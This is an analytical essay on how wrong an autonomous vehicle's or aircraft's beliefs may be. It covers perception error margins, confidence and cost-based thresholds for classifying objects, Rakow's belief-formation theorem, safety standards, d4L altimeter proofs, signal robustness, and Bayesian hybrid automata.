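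Damm and colleagues' rule starts from objects in the world, so it also covers objects missing from the machine's model, such as the woman under the Cruise car. A requirement on near-certain beliefs covers such an object only indirectly, through another belief such as "the road is clear". But Damm and colleagues' rule, read literally, doesn't restrict radar ghosts, because they correspond to no object in the world. A designer who wants to prevent braking for ghosts needs an additional rule that starts from the entries in the model.

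A system's goals determine the margin and the delay it can tolerate. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. A pedestrian comes into sensor range 120 m ahead. The car can cover 80 m before it has to brake, which gives the software 4 seconds to form a correct belief. If the distance estimate may be 5 m too long, only 75 m remain, or 3.75 seconds. Each extra metre of margin therefore shortens the allowed delay by 0.05 seconds. If the car must also stop gently, at 2 m/s², it needs 100 m to stop, and the software has only 1 second even with a perfect distance estimate.

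The wording of the rule leaves open which moment's truth counts. With τ (tau) for the delay, it could mean either of these:

distance(belief at time t, truth at time t) ≤ ε, once the object has been present for at least τ

distance(belief at time t, truth at time t − τ) ≤ ε

Suppose an oncoming car moves at 15 m/s, and the software takes 0.2 seconds to process a perfect measurement of its position. The car moves 3 m in that time. If the margin ε is 1.5 m, the belief breaks the rule when compared with the car's current position, but satisfies it when compared with the position 0.2 seconds ago. A controller that has to brake now needs the rule to hold for the current position. If the designer can only guarantee it for the earlier position, the controller has to add the 3 m to the margin and allow for an error of 4.5 m.

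Software can compensate for the delay by predicting motion, but the prediction gets worse with time. In Part III, Damm and colleagues describe a belief that a red car is at a known position and moves at a constant speed between 10 and 10.8 m/s. After t seconds, the car could be anywhere in a stretch 0.8t metres long. If the controller uses the midpoint, its error grows by at most 0.4 m per second, so the error stays within a 1 m margin for 2.5 seconds without a new measurement.

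### Confidence levels and their justifications

The rule applies to every belief about a relevant object, whether hesitant or near-certain, and allows no failures.

The beliefs themselves do have confidence levels, though. Some are verbal, as when a car facing the low sun believes "with medium confidence" that an oncoming vehicle is a truck, and others are probability distributions. Damm and colleagues assume that each level comes with a justification, which the software builds up as it processes sensor data. The justification can draw on agreement between sensors, consistency over time, physical laws and learned models of behaviour. For example, a vehicle that detects a person ahead computes its confidence and checks that radar and video have consistently supported this belief over the last second.

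A justification is more informative than a bare 0.99 because an engineer can see what the number is based on. But Damm and colleagues describe such checks as necessary but not always sufficient, even for a cautious estimate of confidence. The estimate also depends on assumptions about the environment, the possible failures and the possible attackers. If a sensor can fail in a way the designers did not list, the justification can look complete even when the confidence is far too high.

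When a belief is a distribution, the designer also has to decide how to measure its distance from the truth. If a bell curve has its centre at 115 m and a standard deviation of 5 m, and the true distance is 120 m, the centre is off by 5 m. But the curve assigns a probability of about 16% to distances above 120 m, so the true distance is consistent with the belief. Damm and colleagues suggest a measure called precision, but leave its construction to each application. It is modelled on logics that grade how badly a statement fails, much like the robustness margin.

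### The robot car and the shopping bag

In Part III's example of the car at night, the software's first guess is a bicycle about 115 m ahead. At the next measurement, the object is 75 m away and the software classifies it as a pedestrian. The car slows down because one of its goals is to avoid accidents with pedestrians. Then the software assigns a high probability to the object being a shopping bag. The object is actually a woman. The model correctly shows that she is very close, but the car returns to full speed and kills her.

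All the car's components were working properly, and nothing in the example suggests that the distance estimates were far off. The car's beliefs would have stayed within a margin set in metres the whole time. Damm and colleagues still call the classification a major violation of the quality they demand of perception. They write that the distance between belief and truth has to bound the "criticality of misperceptions", meaning how serious their consequences can be. The car didn't have to identify the woman by name, which had no bearing on its path, but it did have to classify her as a person.

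Part I describes a check that would have detected this change of class. If software classifies an object first as a woman, then as a bicycle and then as a shopping bag, it should treat the latest result as implausible, because physical objects do not change in this way. Damm and colleagues add that a human who saw such changes would become uncertain and act more cautiously; the robot car did the opposite. The test car in Tempe also kept changing its classification of a pedestrian, so the check is useful. However, it detects only changes, so it would have missed the error if the software had classified the woman as a shopping bag from the start.

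### Replacing metres for object classes

Object classes have no natural ε, so a designer needs some other way to decide how wrong a class may be.

One option is to express an error in class in metres, by comparing where each class of object could go. This works when the class matters mainly for predicting motion. If the software classifies a pedestrian as a parked vehicle, its prediction is wrong by 1.4 m for every second that she walks. It doesn't help with the shopping bag, because the woman and the bag would both be directly in front of the car, and the class matters there because it determines whether the car is allowed to hit the object.

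Another option is to ignore any confusion that doesn't change what the machine should do. Rakow mentions that an engineer might tolerate a giant flower pot classified as a litter bin. Similarly, confusing a bicycle with a pedestrian is harmless at 115 m if the car slows down for both. But this approach only sorts errors into harmless and harmful, so it can't capture that one harmful error is much worse than another.

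The designer can assign a penalty to each pair of true and believed class, and the rule then limits the penalty instead of the distance. These penalties are not distances in the mathematical sense, because a distance is the same in both directions and a penalty may not be. Mistaking a pedestrian for a bag can kill someone, so it gets a larger penalty than mistaking a bag for a pedestrian, which leads to an unnecessary stop.

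Costs also determine how much confidence the car needs. Let p be the probability that the object is a pedestrian and 1 − p the probability that it is a bag. Stopping is the better choice on average when

p × cost of hitting a pedestrian > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary stop

Suppose the designer considers hitting a pedestrian 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. The car should then stop whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the car is 98% confident that the object is a shopping bag, the remaining 2% for a pedestrian is about twenty times that limit, so the car should stop. This ratio sets δ in the near-certainty requirement to about 0.001 for this pair of classes.

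The result depends on the weights given to a collision and an unnecessary stop. If a lorry is following closely, an unnecessary stop might be 50 times as bad as on an empty road. The limit for p then rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%, so the car drives on when p is 2%. Someone has to choose these weights for each situation, and they are harder to defend than a braking distance. The calculation also requires calibrated probabilities. If the software assigns a probability of 0.05% when pedestrians make up 2% of such cases, the car will drive on however carefully the designer chose the weights.

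The software can also avoid choosing a class before it has to. In Part III, classes form a hierarchy in which "vehicle" includes "car" and "truck" and permits the behaviour of both. If the software cannot tell whether it has detected a car or a truck, it can use the broader class and still be right. Damm and colleagues describe a car that believes an injured person is lying in its lane 50 m ahead, while a truck or a tractor approaches in the other lane, 250 m away. Before changing lanes, the car has to assume the worst typical behaviour of both kinds of vehicle.

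This works well if the true class is among the alternatives. It fails in another of the paper's examples, an aircraft whose world model contains hail but no volcanic ash, because the software may classify an ash cloud as hail and not steer around it. Broad classes also make a machine slow or overcautious. For example, a car that treats every bag as a possible pedestrian will stop for all of them.

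I think the cost limit comes closest to what Damm and colleagues mean by bounding criticality, though they give no formula for it. Broader classes are a sensible addition because they reduce how often the car has to rely on the costs.

### How formal the rule is

According to Part I, the theory in Part III makes it possible to define the rule formally. Part III supplies an important part of what that definition needs. It describes the history of a system as a trace, which records the configuration of every participant at each moment: its true state, health, goals, available actions and beliefs about the others. Since truth and belief are in the same record, an analyst can compare them at any moment. Part III also defines how a trace continues, through continuous motion, decisions, changes of strategy, and sudden random changes such as noisy measurements.

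But Damm and colleagues state the rule itself only in words. They give no formula for the distance, the margin or the delay, and they leave the exact sets of possible states to each application. To check the rule by calculation, a designer must first supply a distance measure for every kind of belief, a margin and a delay for every goal, and a test of relevance.

The rule may not make sense for participants' beliefs about the "game", meaning the actions open to everyone and their consequences. Each participant in the model has its own picture of the game, and the real game depends partly on what the participants believe they can do. Damm and colleagues therefore note that there need not be a separate ground truth to compare these beliefs with.

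They call the model abstract and "devoid of any tooling" and present it as a basis for discussion. They leave software tools and the calculation of strategies with guaranteed probabilities of success to future work. Their analysis is a set of hazard tables for radio communication in a cockpit. In one entry, they rate a misunderstanding between pilots as probable and its consequences as major, which makes it a high risk. The tables show that listing beliefs explicitly is useful when looking for hazards. They don't test the formal theory, because they say the tables need only the structure of the system.

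### Belief formation as a strategy

In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"), Rakow (2022) proves a theorem about beliefs, which is possible because the framework leaves out probabilities and continuous motion. It models the world as a finite set of states connected by the actions of the machine and its environment. A belief is a set of alternative realities that the machine considers possible, each with its own past, present and possible futures. The machine has no degrees of confidence and takes a statement as known if it holds in all of these realities.

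A belief formation function assigns a belief to each history of observations, given the machine's built-in or received knowledge. This knowledge can be false, since it is only what the machine treats as certain. Rakow regards the function as a strategy in a game, because the choice of belief affects how the machine acts and so whether it reaches its goals.

The opponent in this game is the environment. The machine has to succeed against every sequence of moves that the world model permits. This suits safety work, because nobody has to estimate how likely a dangerous sequence is. But the guarantee covers only moves in the model, and if the designers add very unlikely moves to be safe, the machine may have no successful strategy left.

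In Rakow's running example, two cars approach each other in separate lanes, and one of them, an autonomous car, has to turn across the other's lane without a collision. It can turn safely only if the other car is fast, because a fast car will already have passed the junction. The autonomous car cannot detect the other car's speed directly, so it infers it from colour, since red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. Its colour sensor confuses the two colours at a distance, so the car starts with a false belief about the other car's speed. This does no harm, because its first move is one step forward in either case. After that step the sensor works correctly, and the car corrects its belief before it has to decide whether to turn. This is a simple case of a permissible delay, because the belief only has to be right by the time the decision depends on it.

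Rakow calls a machine autonomous-decisive if its actions always belong to a strategy that is best according to its current belief, and if it does at least as well in the world model as any strategy that uses the same observations directly. The theorem applies once a designer has fixed the world model, the goals, the observations, the knowledge and a finite set of possible beliefs. An algorithm can then determine whether any belief formation makes such a machine achieve its goals up to a chosen priority, and can construct such a belief formation if one exists.

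The proof, which Rakow gives as a sketch, works as follows:

1. For each possible belief, find the actions that would be best if the belief were true.
2. Remove from the world model every action that no permitted belief justifies.
3. Search the remaining model for a strategy that achieves the goals.
4. For each history of observations, choose a belief that justifies the action in that strategy.

In the last step, the algorithm chooses a belief because it leads to the right action. The belief has to agree with the machine's knowledge, but it doesn't have to be close to the truth.

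Rakow deliberately does not require beliefs to be rational. Several components may together produce a machine's belief without any part making the result coherent. In the 2023 paper, a machine may believe that an object is a house at one moment and a tree at the next. The paper also describes a car whose sensor always confuses red and blue, so its belief about another car's colour is always wrong. But in the realities the car considers possible, the link between colour and the right action is also reversed, so the two errors cancel and the car always acts correctly.

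Damm and colleagues' rule would reject this car if the colour counts as relevant, while Rakow's definition accepts it. The argument for accepting it is that a machine with limited memory should store only what it needs to act well. But the errors cancel only while the world behaves like the model. If a mechanic repairs the sensor, the car will turn in front of slow cars. Any person or other program that reads the car's beliefs will also get false information. Rakow notes that engineers can demand a closer match with the truth by adding statements to the machine's knowledge.

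The theorem is most useful when the answer is no, because the designers then know before they build anything that they have to change the sensors, the possible beliefs, the available actions or the goals. A positive answer establishes less because it applies only to the world model, which Rakow treats as the ground truth during design. Later work has to deal with the difference between that model and the real world. A positive answer also doesn't show that a particular neural network forms the required beliefs, or how often a real sensor will be wrong.

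A positive answer also depends on which goals the designer requires. The 2022 definition compares the machine only with strategies that have the same observations. A nearly blind car can therefore qualify if no other strategy could do better with its sensors, even though it fails at every goal except a trivial one. The 2023 paper sets a higher standard by comparing the machine with a strategy that has access to the complete truth of the world model.

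Calculation time is another obstacle. Finding a strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that the worst-case time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ with problem size n. This expression equals 256 for n = 3 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. Rakow intends the method for small, abstract models early in a design.

### What safety standards ask for

The general safety standards for autonomous vehicles and machine learning mostly call for developers to choose suitable limits and argue that the product meets them. They do not set a margin like ε or a minimum confidence like 1 − δ.

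ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise even though nothing is broken. The robot car fits this description because all its components were working. Under the standard, the manufacturer defines what remaining risk is acceptable and chooses the values of its testing targets. Patel and Jung's limits for laser-scanner detections are an example of such targets. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle and support them with evidence in an assurance argument. Like ISO 21448, it contains no general limit for perception error.

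UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current, third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), and the previous edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking. The standard centers on the safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Damm and colleagues' rule could serve as a claim in a safety case. For example, a developer might claim that the car's belief about a pedestrian's position is within 1.5 m of the truth after half a second, and support this with test drives. An assessor would examine the evidence, but UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the 1.5 m margin.

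The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning and has begun to turn it into rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* says Issue 02 of the guidance was published on 6 March 2024 and lists an Issue 03 for 2024 to 2027. The guidance asks applicants for quantified bounds on how much worse a trained model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. This is closer to a numerical requirement than anything in UL 4600, but the applicant still supplies the number.

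EASA's first proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them (Level 2). Neither level includes a machine that acts entirely on its own beliefs. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

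It makes sense for general standards to leave the numbers open, because a margin of 1.5 m may be adequate for a truck on an empty motorway but far too large for a taxi in a narrow street. Damm and colleagues make the margin depend on goals for the same reason. Fixed numerical limits are practical for a narrower task, such as satellite navigation during an aircraft's approach. The disadvantage of the general standards is that two companies can follow the same one with very different limits, so anyone who wants to know how wrong a vehicle's beliefs are allowed to be has to read its safety case.

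## An aircraft with an imprecise altimeter

Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that an aircraft stays above the ground when its pilot, human or automatic, relies on an altimeter with a known error bound. The task is narrow enough for the proof to cover both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's beliefs. Their logic, d4L, extends differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving the safety of machines that move continuously but are controlled in discrete steps. Differential dynamic logic describes only the real world, and d4L adds the pilot's beliefs about it. Unlike Rakow's finite models, d4L treats altitude as a real number.

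### Facts, beliefs and learning

d4L keeps the true altitude separate from a set of possible worlds, which are the situations that the pilot cannot tell apart. Each possible world has its own value for the perceived altitude. The pilot believes a statement if it holds in all of these worlds and considers it possible if it holds in at least one.

Suppose the perceived altitude ranges from 1,050 to 1,250 feet across the possible worlds. The pilot then believes that the aircraft is above 1,000 feet and considers it possible that it is above 1,200 feet. The true altitude could still be 600 feet, because the definitions don't require the real state to match any of the possible worlds. B(alt_a > 1,000) expresses the belief and P(alt_a > 1,200) expresses the possibility, where alt_a is the perceived altitude and alt is the true altitude. There are no probabilities, so a single contrary possible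 world rules out a belief.

Beliefs change only through a learning operator, written L. It runs a short program in every possible world, and all the outcomes become the new possible worlds, while the real state stays the same. To read the altimeter, the pilot first forgets the old value, so that the perceived altitude could be any number. A test then removes every world in which the perceived altitude is incompatible with the true altitude and the error bound. Forgetting is necessary because a test can only remove worlds. Without forgetting, if the aircraft had descended from 1,150 feet to 150 feet, the old values would all be too high and the test would leave no worlds.

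A pilot can also learn that one of two things has happened without learning which. For example, one warning light might mean either "low altitude" or "altimeter fault", and a pilot who sees it has to consider both possible. If each had its own light, the pilot would know which had happened. Martins and colleagues show that a natural-looking proof rule that treats these two situations alike would allow false conclusions, so they give separate rules for learned choices.

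The system repeats a loop in which the pilot observes, decides and then lets the aircraft move. The safety claim has this form:

start condition → [(observe; decide; move)*] safe

The star means any number of repetitions, including none, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

### When the pilot may descend

In the example, the aircraft either climbs or descends at 1,000 feet per second. No airliner descends nearly that fast, but the number keeps the arithmetic simple. The pilot makes a new decision after at most one second. With a perfect altimeter, the pilot could safely descend from any altitude above 1,000 feet, because the aircraft loses at most 1,000 feet before the next decision. With an error bound of ε, the rule for descending becomes:

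perceived altitude − ε > 1,000 feet

If ε is 100 feet, the reading must exceed 1,100 feet. The pilot may climb at any time.

To prove this is safe, suppose the altimeter never reads 100 feet or more too high. Let m be its reading and h the true altitude, both in feet.

1. At the start, the aircraft is above the ground, so h > 0.
2. If the pilot climbs, h increases and stays above 0.
3. If the pilot descends, the rule guarantees that m − 100 > 1,000. Since the reading is less than 100 feet too high, h > m − 100, and therefore h > 1,000.
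4. After t seconds of descent, the altitude is h − 1,000t. Since t is at most 1, this is at least h − 1,000, which is above 0.
5. The aircraft therefore stays above the ground until the next decision, where the same argument applies again. By induction, it stays above the ground for any number of decisions.

For example, if the altimeter reads 1,150 feet, the true altitude is above 1,050 feet, and after one second of descent the aircraft is still more than 50 feet up. Step 3 is the same comparison as in the first section, between the robustness margin (here 150 feet) and ε (here 100 feet).

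### The direction of the error

The proof limits only how far too high the altimeter can read. An altimeter that reads too low makes the pilot climb unnecessarily, but it can't make the aircraft hit the ground.

The first observation formula in Martins and colleagues' paper, alt − alt_a < ε, limits how far the perceived altitude can fall below the true altitude, but not how far it can rise above it. Suppose ε is 100 feet, the aircraft is at 500 feet, and the pilot perceives 5,000 feet. The difference alt − alt_a is −4,500 feet, which is less than ε, so the formula holds even though the pilot descends and the aircraft hits the ground half a second later.

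Their next two examples use the condition (alt_a − alt)² ≤ ε², which keeps the perceived altitude within ε of the true one and so includes the bound the proof needs. The proof of their full controller uses alt_a − alt < ε, a one-sided bound in the correct direction, so the slip in the first example does not affect the theorem.

Whether it is more dangerous for the altimeter to read too high or too low depends on the action. If the aircraft also had to stay below 10,000 feet because of traffic above, an altimeter that reads too low could lead the pilot to climb through that limit. A designer who uses one altimeter for both purposes needs the two-sided bound. An error bound without a direction, such as "accurate to 100 feet", is normally two-sided, but this has to be explicit in a formula.

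### The full controller

The full controller replaces the one-second interval with any positive time T. Altitude is measured in thousands of feet, and the aircraft loses T units of altitude in T seconds of descent. The pilot descends if B(alt_a − T − ε > 0) holds and climbs if P(alt_a − T − ε ≤ 0) holds. Exactly one of these conditions is true at any moment, so the pilot can always take one of the two actions. Martins and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts above the ground is above it after every possible run.

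Their proof has the same structure as the five steps above, except that step 3 has to get from beliefs to a fact:

- From the observation, the pilot believes that alt > alt_a − ε.
- From the rule for descending, the pilot believes that alt_a > T + ε.
- Together, these give B(alt > T).

The last statement no longer mentions the perceived altitude. Since the true altitude is the same in every possible world, B(alt > T) holds exactly when alt > T. The rest is a proof about motion in the older logic. Martins and colleagues consider this separation useful because engineers can reason about beliefs and physics one at a time. They also prove that their rules for learning are sound, meaning the rules never lead from valid statements to an invalid one.

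The theorem assumes that the altimeter always respects its bound. The test in the learning step removes every perceived altitude that is too high, so the model contains no run with a larger error. This is the never-fail reading of the requirement, and it does not cover a fault like the one in Lion Air flight 610's angle-of-attack sensor. Martins and colleagues suggest that when a pilot cannot trust the bound, safety may depend on very conservative actions, such as flying straight and level. The model also simplifies the physics by letting the aircraft switch instantly between climbing and descending and by treating its vertical speed as exact.

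The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the pilot ever begins the descent that makes the example interesting. Under the paper's definitions, the pilot never descends, because the one-sided bound alt_a − alt < ε sets no lower limit on the perceived altitude. After forgetting the old value, the pilot considers every altitude below alt + ε possible, including zero. So even at 30,000 feet, P(alt_a − T − ε ≤ 0) is true and the pilot climbs.

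With the two-sided bound, the pilot can descend. If ε is 100 feet and T is one second, the possible perceived altitudes lie within 100 feet of the true one, so they all exceed 1,100 feet once the aircraft is above 1,200 feet. A belief in d4L has to hold for every value the altimeter could have shown, not only the one it did show, so this is still stricter than the rule for a single reading, which sometimes permits a descent from just above 1,000 feet. A designer could get the 1,100-foot rule exactly by storing the actual reading as part of the real state and letting the pilot consider all altitudes within ε of it.

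### Conditions that extend over time

The rule for descending applies to a single moment, but many requirements cover a period of flight. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both satisfy the condition "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One barely satisfies the condition, and a little added noise makes the signal violate it.

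The distance between two signals here is the largest difference between them at any moment. If a signal satisfies a condition, its robustness degree is its distance from the set of signals that violate the condition. If it violates the condition, the degree is minus its distance from the set of signals that satisfy it. Changing a signal by less than this distance therefore cannot change whether it satisfies the condition.

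Computing the degree directly is usually impractical because it involves the set of all signals that satisfy the condition. Fainekos and Pappas therefore calculate an estimate from the signal itself. It uses the margins for thresholds, "and" and "or" from the first section, with these additions:

- "Not A" has the margin of A with its sign reversed.
- "Always A" has the smallest margin that A has at any moment in the period.
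- "Eventually A" has the largest.
- "A until B" requires B to become true at some moment and A to hold before then. For each candidate moment, take the smaller of B's margin at that moment and A's smallest margin before it. The result is the largest of these values.

They prove that the size of the estimate never exceeds the size of the robustness degree. It follows that

margin of the measured signal > ε ⟹ the condition holds for every signal within ε of it

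If the sensor's error is never more than ε, the true signal is always within ε of the measured one. The guarantee for single thresholds also holds for combinations of them, because reversing a margin's sign or taking the smallest or largest of several margins cannot increase the effect of an error.

As an example, take the condition that an aircraft always stays above 1,000 feet and at some point rises above 1,500 feet. The altimeter gives five readings:

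| Time (seconds) | Reading (feet) | Margin for "above 1,000" | Margin for "above 1,500" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,400 | 400 | −100 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 250 | −250 |
| 10 | 1,180 | 180 | −320 |
| 15 | 1,320 | 320 | −180 |
| 20 | 1,650 | 650 | 150 |

The margin for "always above 1,000" is the smallest in its column, 180 feet, and the margin for "eventually above 1,500" is the largest in its column, 150 feet. The margin for the whole condition is the smaller of these, 150 feet. If ε is 100 feet, the true altitudes at these five moments satisfy the condition, but if ε is 160 feet, the readings don't guarantee it. The altimeter could have read 160 feet too high each time, and the highest true altitude would then be 1,490 feet.

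The altimeter does not measure the altitude between readings. Fainekos and Pappas handle this by limiting how much the signal can change between samples. In the example, an ε of 100 feet means the true altitude is at least 1,080 feet at every reading. Every moment of the flight is within 2.5 seconds of a reading, so the aircraft stays above 1,000 feet throughout if its vertical speed is below 32 feet per second, or about 1,900 feet per minute.

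The estimate can be too low. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that is constantly 0 and a condition that the value always lies between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by anything less than 2 without breaking the condition, but the estimate is only 1 because the calculation considers each range separately. An estimate above ε is still a guarantee, but a smaller positive one may simply be too low. For a condition built only from thresholds, "and" and "always", the estimate is exact whenever the signal satisfies the condition.

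This way of calculating margins is still the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). Its main weakness for sensors is that it ignores connections between errors at different times. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, avoid this by modelling systematic error as a constant offset, separate from random error. Suppose the 100 feet of possible error consist of an offset of up to 90 feet and a random error of up to 10 feet, and the readings at 10 and 15 seconds show a climb of 140 feet. The offset is the same in both readings, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the aircraft climbed between 120 and 160 feet. If the two errors could independently be as large as 100 feet, the true change in altitude could be anything from a loss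 of 60 feet to a gain of 340 feet.

Knowing that the offset is constant can also reveal violations. Suppose the aircraft must stay between 1,000 and 1,300 feet, and the altimeter reads 950 feet and later 1,350 feet. Each reading could be 50 feet off, so either alone is compatible with a permitted altitude. But for the aircraft to have been in range both times, the offset would have to be at least 40 feet downwards at the first reading and at least 40 feet upwards at the second. A constant offset can't be both, so the aircraft must have left the permitted range at least once. Finkbeiner and colleagues show this effect for a warehouse robot. A monitor that judged each moment separately accepted the robot's path, but an analysis of the complete record showed that no possible true path met the conditions.

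### Noise as a disturbance

None of these calculations with margins mentions belief, and the five-step proof for the altimeter doesn't need it either. Control theorists usually treat sensor noise as a disturbance, an unknown but bounded term in the equations of motion. Goebel, Hespanha and colleagues, in *Hybrid Systems*, the work that Martins and colleagues cite for this view, start with a system that moves according to x′ = f(x), where x is its state and x′ the rate at which the state changes. They replace the equation with

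x′ = f(x + d₁) + d₂

Here x + d₁ is the state as the controller measures it, and d₂ disturbs the motion itself. Four similar terms disturb the system's sudden jumps and the conditions for when it moves smoothly and when it jumps. The altimeter reads h + d, and step 3 of the proof works for every d below 100 feet.

One of their examples shows that noise can matter however small it is. A vehicle on a track with a mark at every metre always drives towards the nearest mark at 1 m/s. With perfect measurements, it reaches a mark within half a second. But if it starts halfway between two marks, a tiny measurement error determines which seems nearer. An error that keeps changing sign at the wrong moments can hold the vehicle near the halfway point indefinitely. The problem disappears if the vehicle measures its position only at intervals and carries out each decision before it measures again.

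Goebel and colleagues fix the mathematics by counting every borderline behaviour, such as staying at the halfway point, as a possible behaviour of the system. In *A feedback control motivation for generalized solutions to hybrid systems*, Sanfelice, Goebel and Teel show that this definition allows exactly the behaviours that measurement noise can produce. If a system still settles at its target under the wider definition, and meets some technical conditions, it tolerates some amount of disturbance. The result doesn't give the amount, so an engineer whose altimeter can be off by 100 feet still has to calculate whether the system tolerates that error.

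The older logic without beliefs can also handle a known error bound. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) prove that robots avoid collisions despite uncertain measurements of position and speed. Their proof covers every value a sensor could return within its error range.

Martins and colleagues acknowledge that their altimeter example can be translated into the older logic in the same way. The perceived altitude becomes an ordinary variable that can take any value within the error bound, and the pilot compares it with the threshold. But they give several reasons for modelling belief anyway.

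They argue that a disturbance term doesn't represent the steps from observation through reasoning to action, which designers need to see to write malfunction checklists or advice for pilots. Their motivating case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors temporarily failed. According to the project summary *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, one pilot appears to have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast and the other that it was stalling. Each acted reasonably given his belief, but their actions cancelled out and the aircraft remained in a stall. A single noise term on the airspeed would not represent this disagreement. d4L can give each pilot a separate set of possible worlds, but it only covers beliefs about the physical world, so it cannot express that one pilot wrongly assumes the other agrees.

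Another argument concerns readability. Martins and colleagues describe a pilot who descends quickly if the aircraft is certainly well above its cruising altitude, and at half that speed if it only might be. With a cruising altitude of 10,000 feet, an ε of 100 feet and one second between decisions, their translation gives a threshold of 11,100 feet for the fast descent and 10,900 feet for the slow one. The formulas differ only in whether ε is subtracted or added, and a reader has to work out that subtracting it expresses certainty and adding it expresses possibility. More complicated kinds of noise quickly make the translation harder to get right.

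This argument is weaker than it looks, because the full controller contains a subtle mistake of the kind explicit beliefs are supposed to prevent. The translated version compares a single reading with the threshold, so its pilot can descend, while the pilot in the d4L version cannot.

Their best argument is about liveness, the property that a system can achieve something and not merely avoid harm. A safety proof covers every run, so it includes the worst altimeter error. A liveness proof needs only one successful run, and in the translated version that run can have a convenient error. For an aircraft at 1,050 feet, such a proof could assume a reading of 1,140 feet and conclude that the pilot can descend, although an accurate reading would forbid it. In d4L, the pilot must believe that descending is safe, so the proof must account for every possible perceived altitude even when it needs only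 one run. An attempt to prove in d4L that the pilot can descend would also have failed for the published controller, revealing that its one-sided bound was too weak.

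## A car that estimates where another car is

The altimeter proof allows for the worst permitted error at every reading, however many readings the pilot takes. A vehicle that watches another vehicle usually measures it many times, so random errors partly cancel. A worst-case bound cannot represent this gain in accuracy. Kröger and Fränzle (2021) therefore make the vehicle's running estimate part of the formal model in *Bayesian hybrid automata*. Kröger and Fränzle (2022) give the full definitions in *Bayesian Hybrid Automata*, where the estimate is a probability distribution that changes with each measurement.

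A hybrid automaton is a model of a machine that switches between a few modes, such as "run" and "stop". Each mode has its own equation of motion, and conditions called guards determine when the machine may switch.

### The parked car

In the driving example, a car approaches a parked car that may stick out into its lane. Oncoming traffic leaves no room to swerve, so the car must either drive straight past or stop. It knows its own position exactly, but it has to measure how far the parked car sticks out. It takes one measurement per time unit, and it either drives at a speed of 1 or stands still. The design is safe if the car never reaches the parked car when there is no room, and live if it eventually passes when there is room.

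Kröger and Fränzle compare three older kinds of model with their own:

| Treatment of measurement error | Safe? | Live? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | yes | yes |
| Any error up to a bound, always the worst one | yes, if the safety margin is large enough | no, the car may wait forever at a narrow gap |
| Random, car uses only the latest reading | no, a collision is certain in the long run | yes |
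| Random, car combines all readings | collisions very rare in simulation | yes in simulation, and it passes sooner |

The verdict in the first row is too optimistic because real sensors have errors. In the worst-case model, suppose the error bound and the safety margin are both 1.5 units, so the car moves only if it measures a gap of more than 1.5. If the true gap is 2.5, the worst error reduces every measured gap to 1.0 and the car never moves. The car does pass if the true gap exceeds the margin plus the error bound, here 3 units. Kröger and Fränzle show this in their own case analysis, so their conclusion that liveness is impossible in this model is slightly too strong.

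In the model that uses only the latest reading, wrong readings can make the car creep forward until it hits the parked car. Suppose there is no room and one reading in 100 is wrong enough to start the car. Each such reading moves it forward one unit. The parked car is 73.75 units away, so the car hits it after about 7,400 readings on average.

### An estimate inside the model

Kröger and Fränzle's version stores an estimate and its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Each measurement changes them as follows:

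new precision = old precision + sensor precision

new estimate = (old precision × old estimate + sensor precision × reading) / new precision

These are the Kalman filter's update rules for a quantity that does not change. The Kalman filter is a standard method for combining noisy measurements. The car may move only if the distribution gives a probability of at least 0.9 that there is room, so δ in the near-certainty requirement is 0.1.

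This guard acts as a safety margin that shrinks as readings accumulate. If a single reading has a standard deviation of 2 units, the estimated gap must be at least 2.6 units after one reading, 0.64 after 16 and 0.26 after 100.

Kröger and Fränzle simulated two cases 3,000 times each, one with 1.775 units of room and one in which the cars overlap by 1.225 units. With room, the filtered car soon drove steadily and passed much earlier than the car that used only the latest reading. Without room, it almost always stopped, and the probability of a collision stayed very small throughout the simulated period. Collisions are rare even with a threshold of 0.9 because one wrong decision moves the car by only one unit. A collision takes 74 wrong decisions, and by then the estimate draws on at least 74 readings.

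The simulated errors had exactly the distribution that the filter assumed, which favours the filter. Suppose instead that every reading is 1.5 units too low. In the case without room, the estimate of the parked car's position settles at 6.6 instead of 8.1. The moving car has room only if that position is below 6.875, so its confidence that there is room rises towards 1 and it drives into the parked car. The worst-case model with a margin of 1.5 would have kept it stopped.

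### Degrees of belief in a logic

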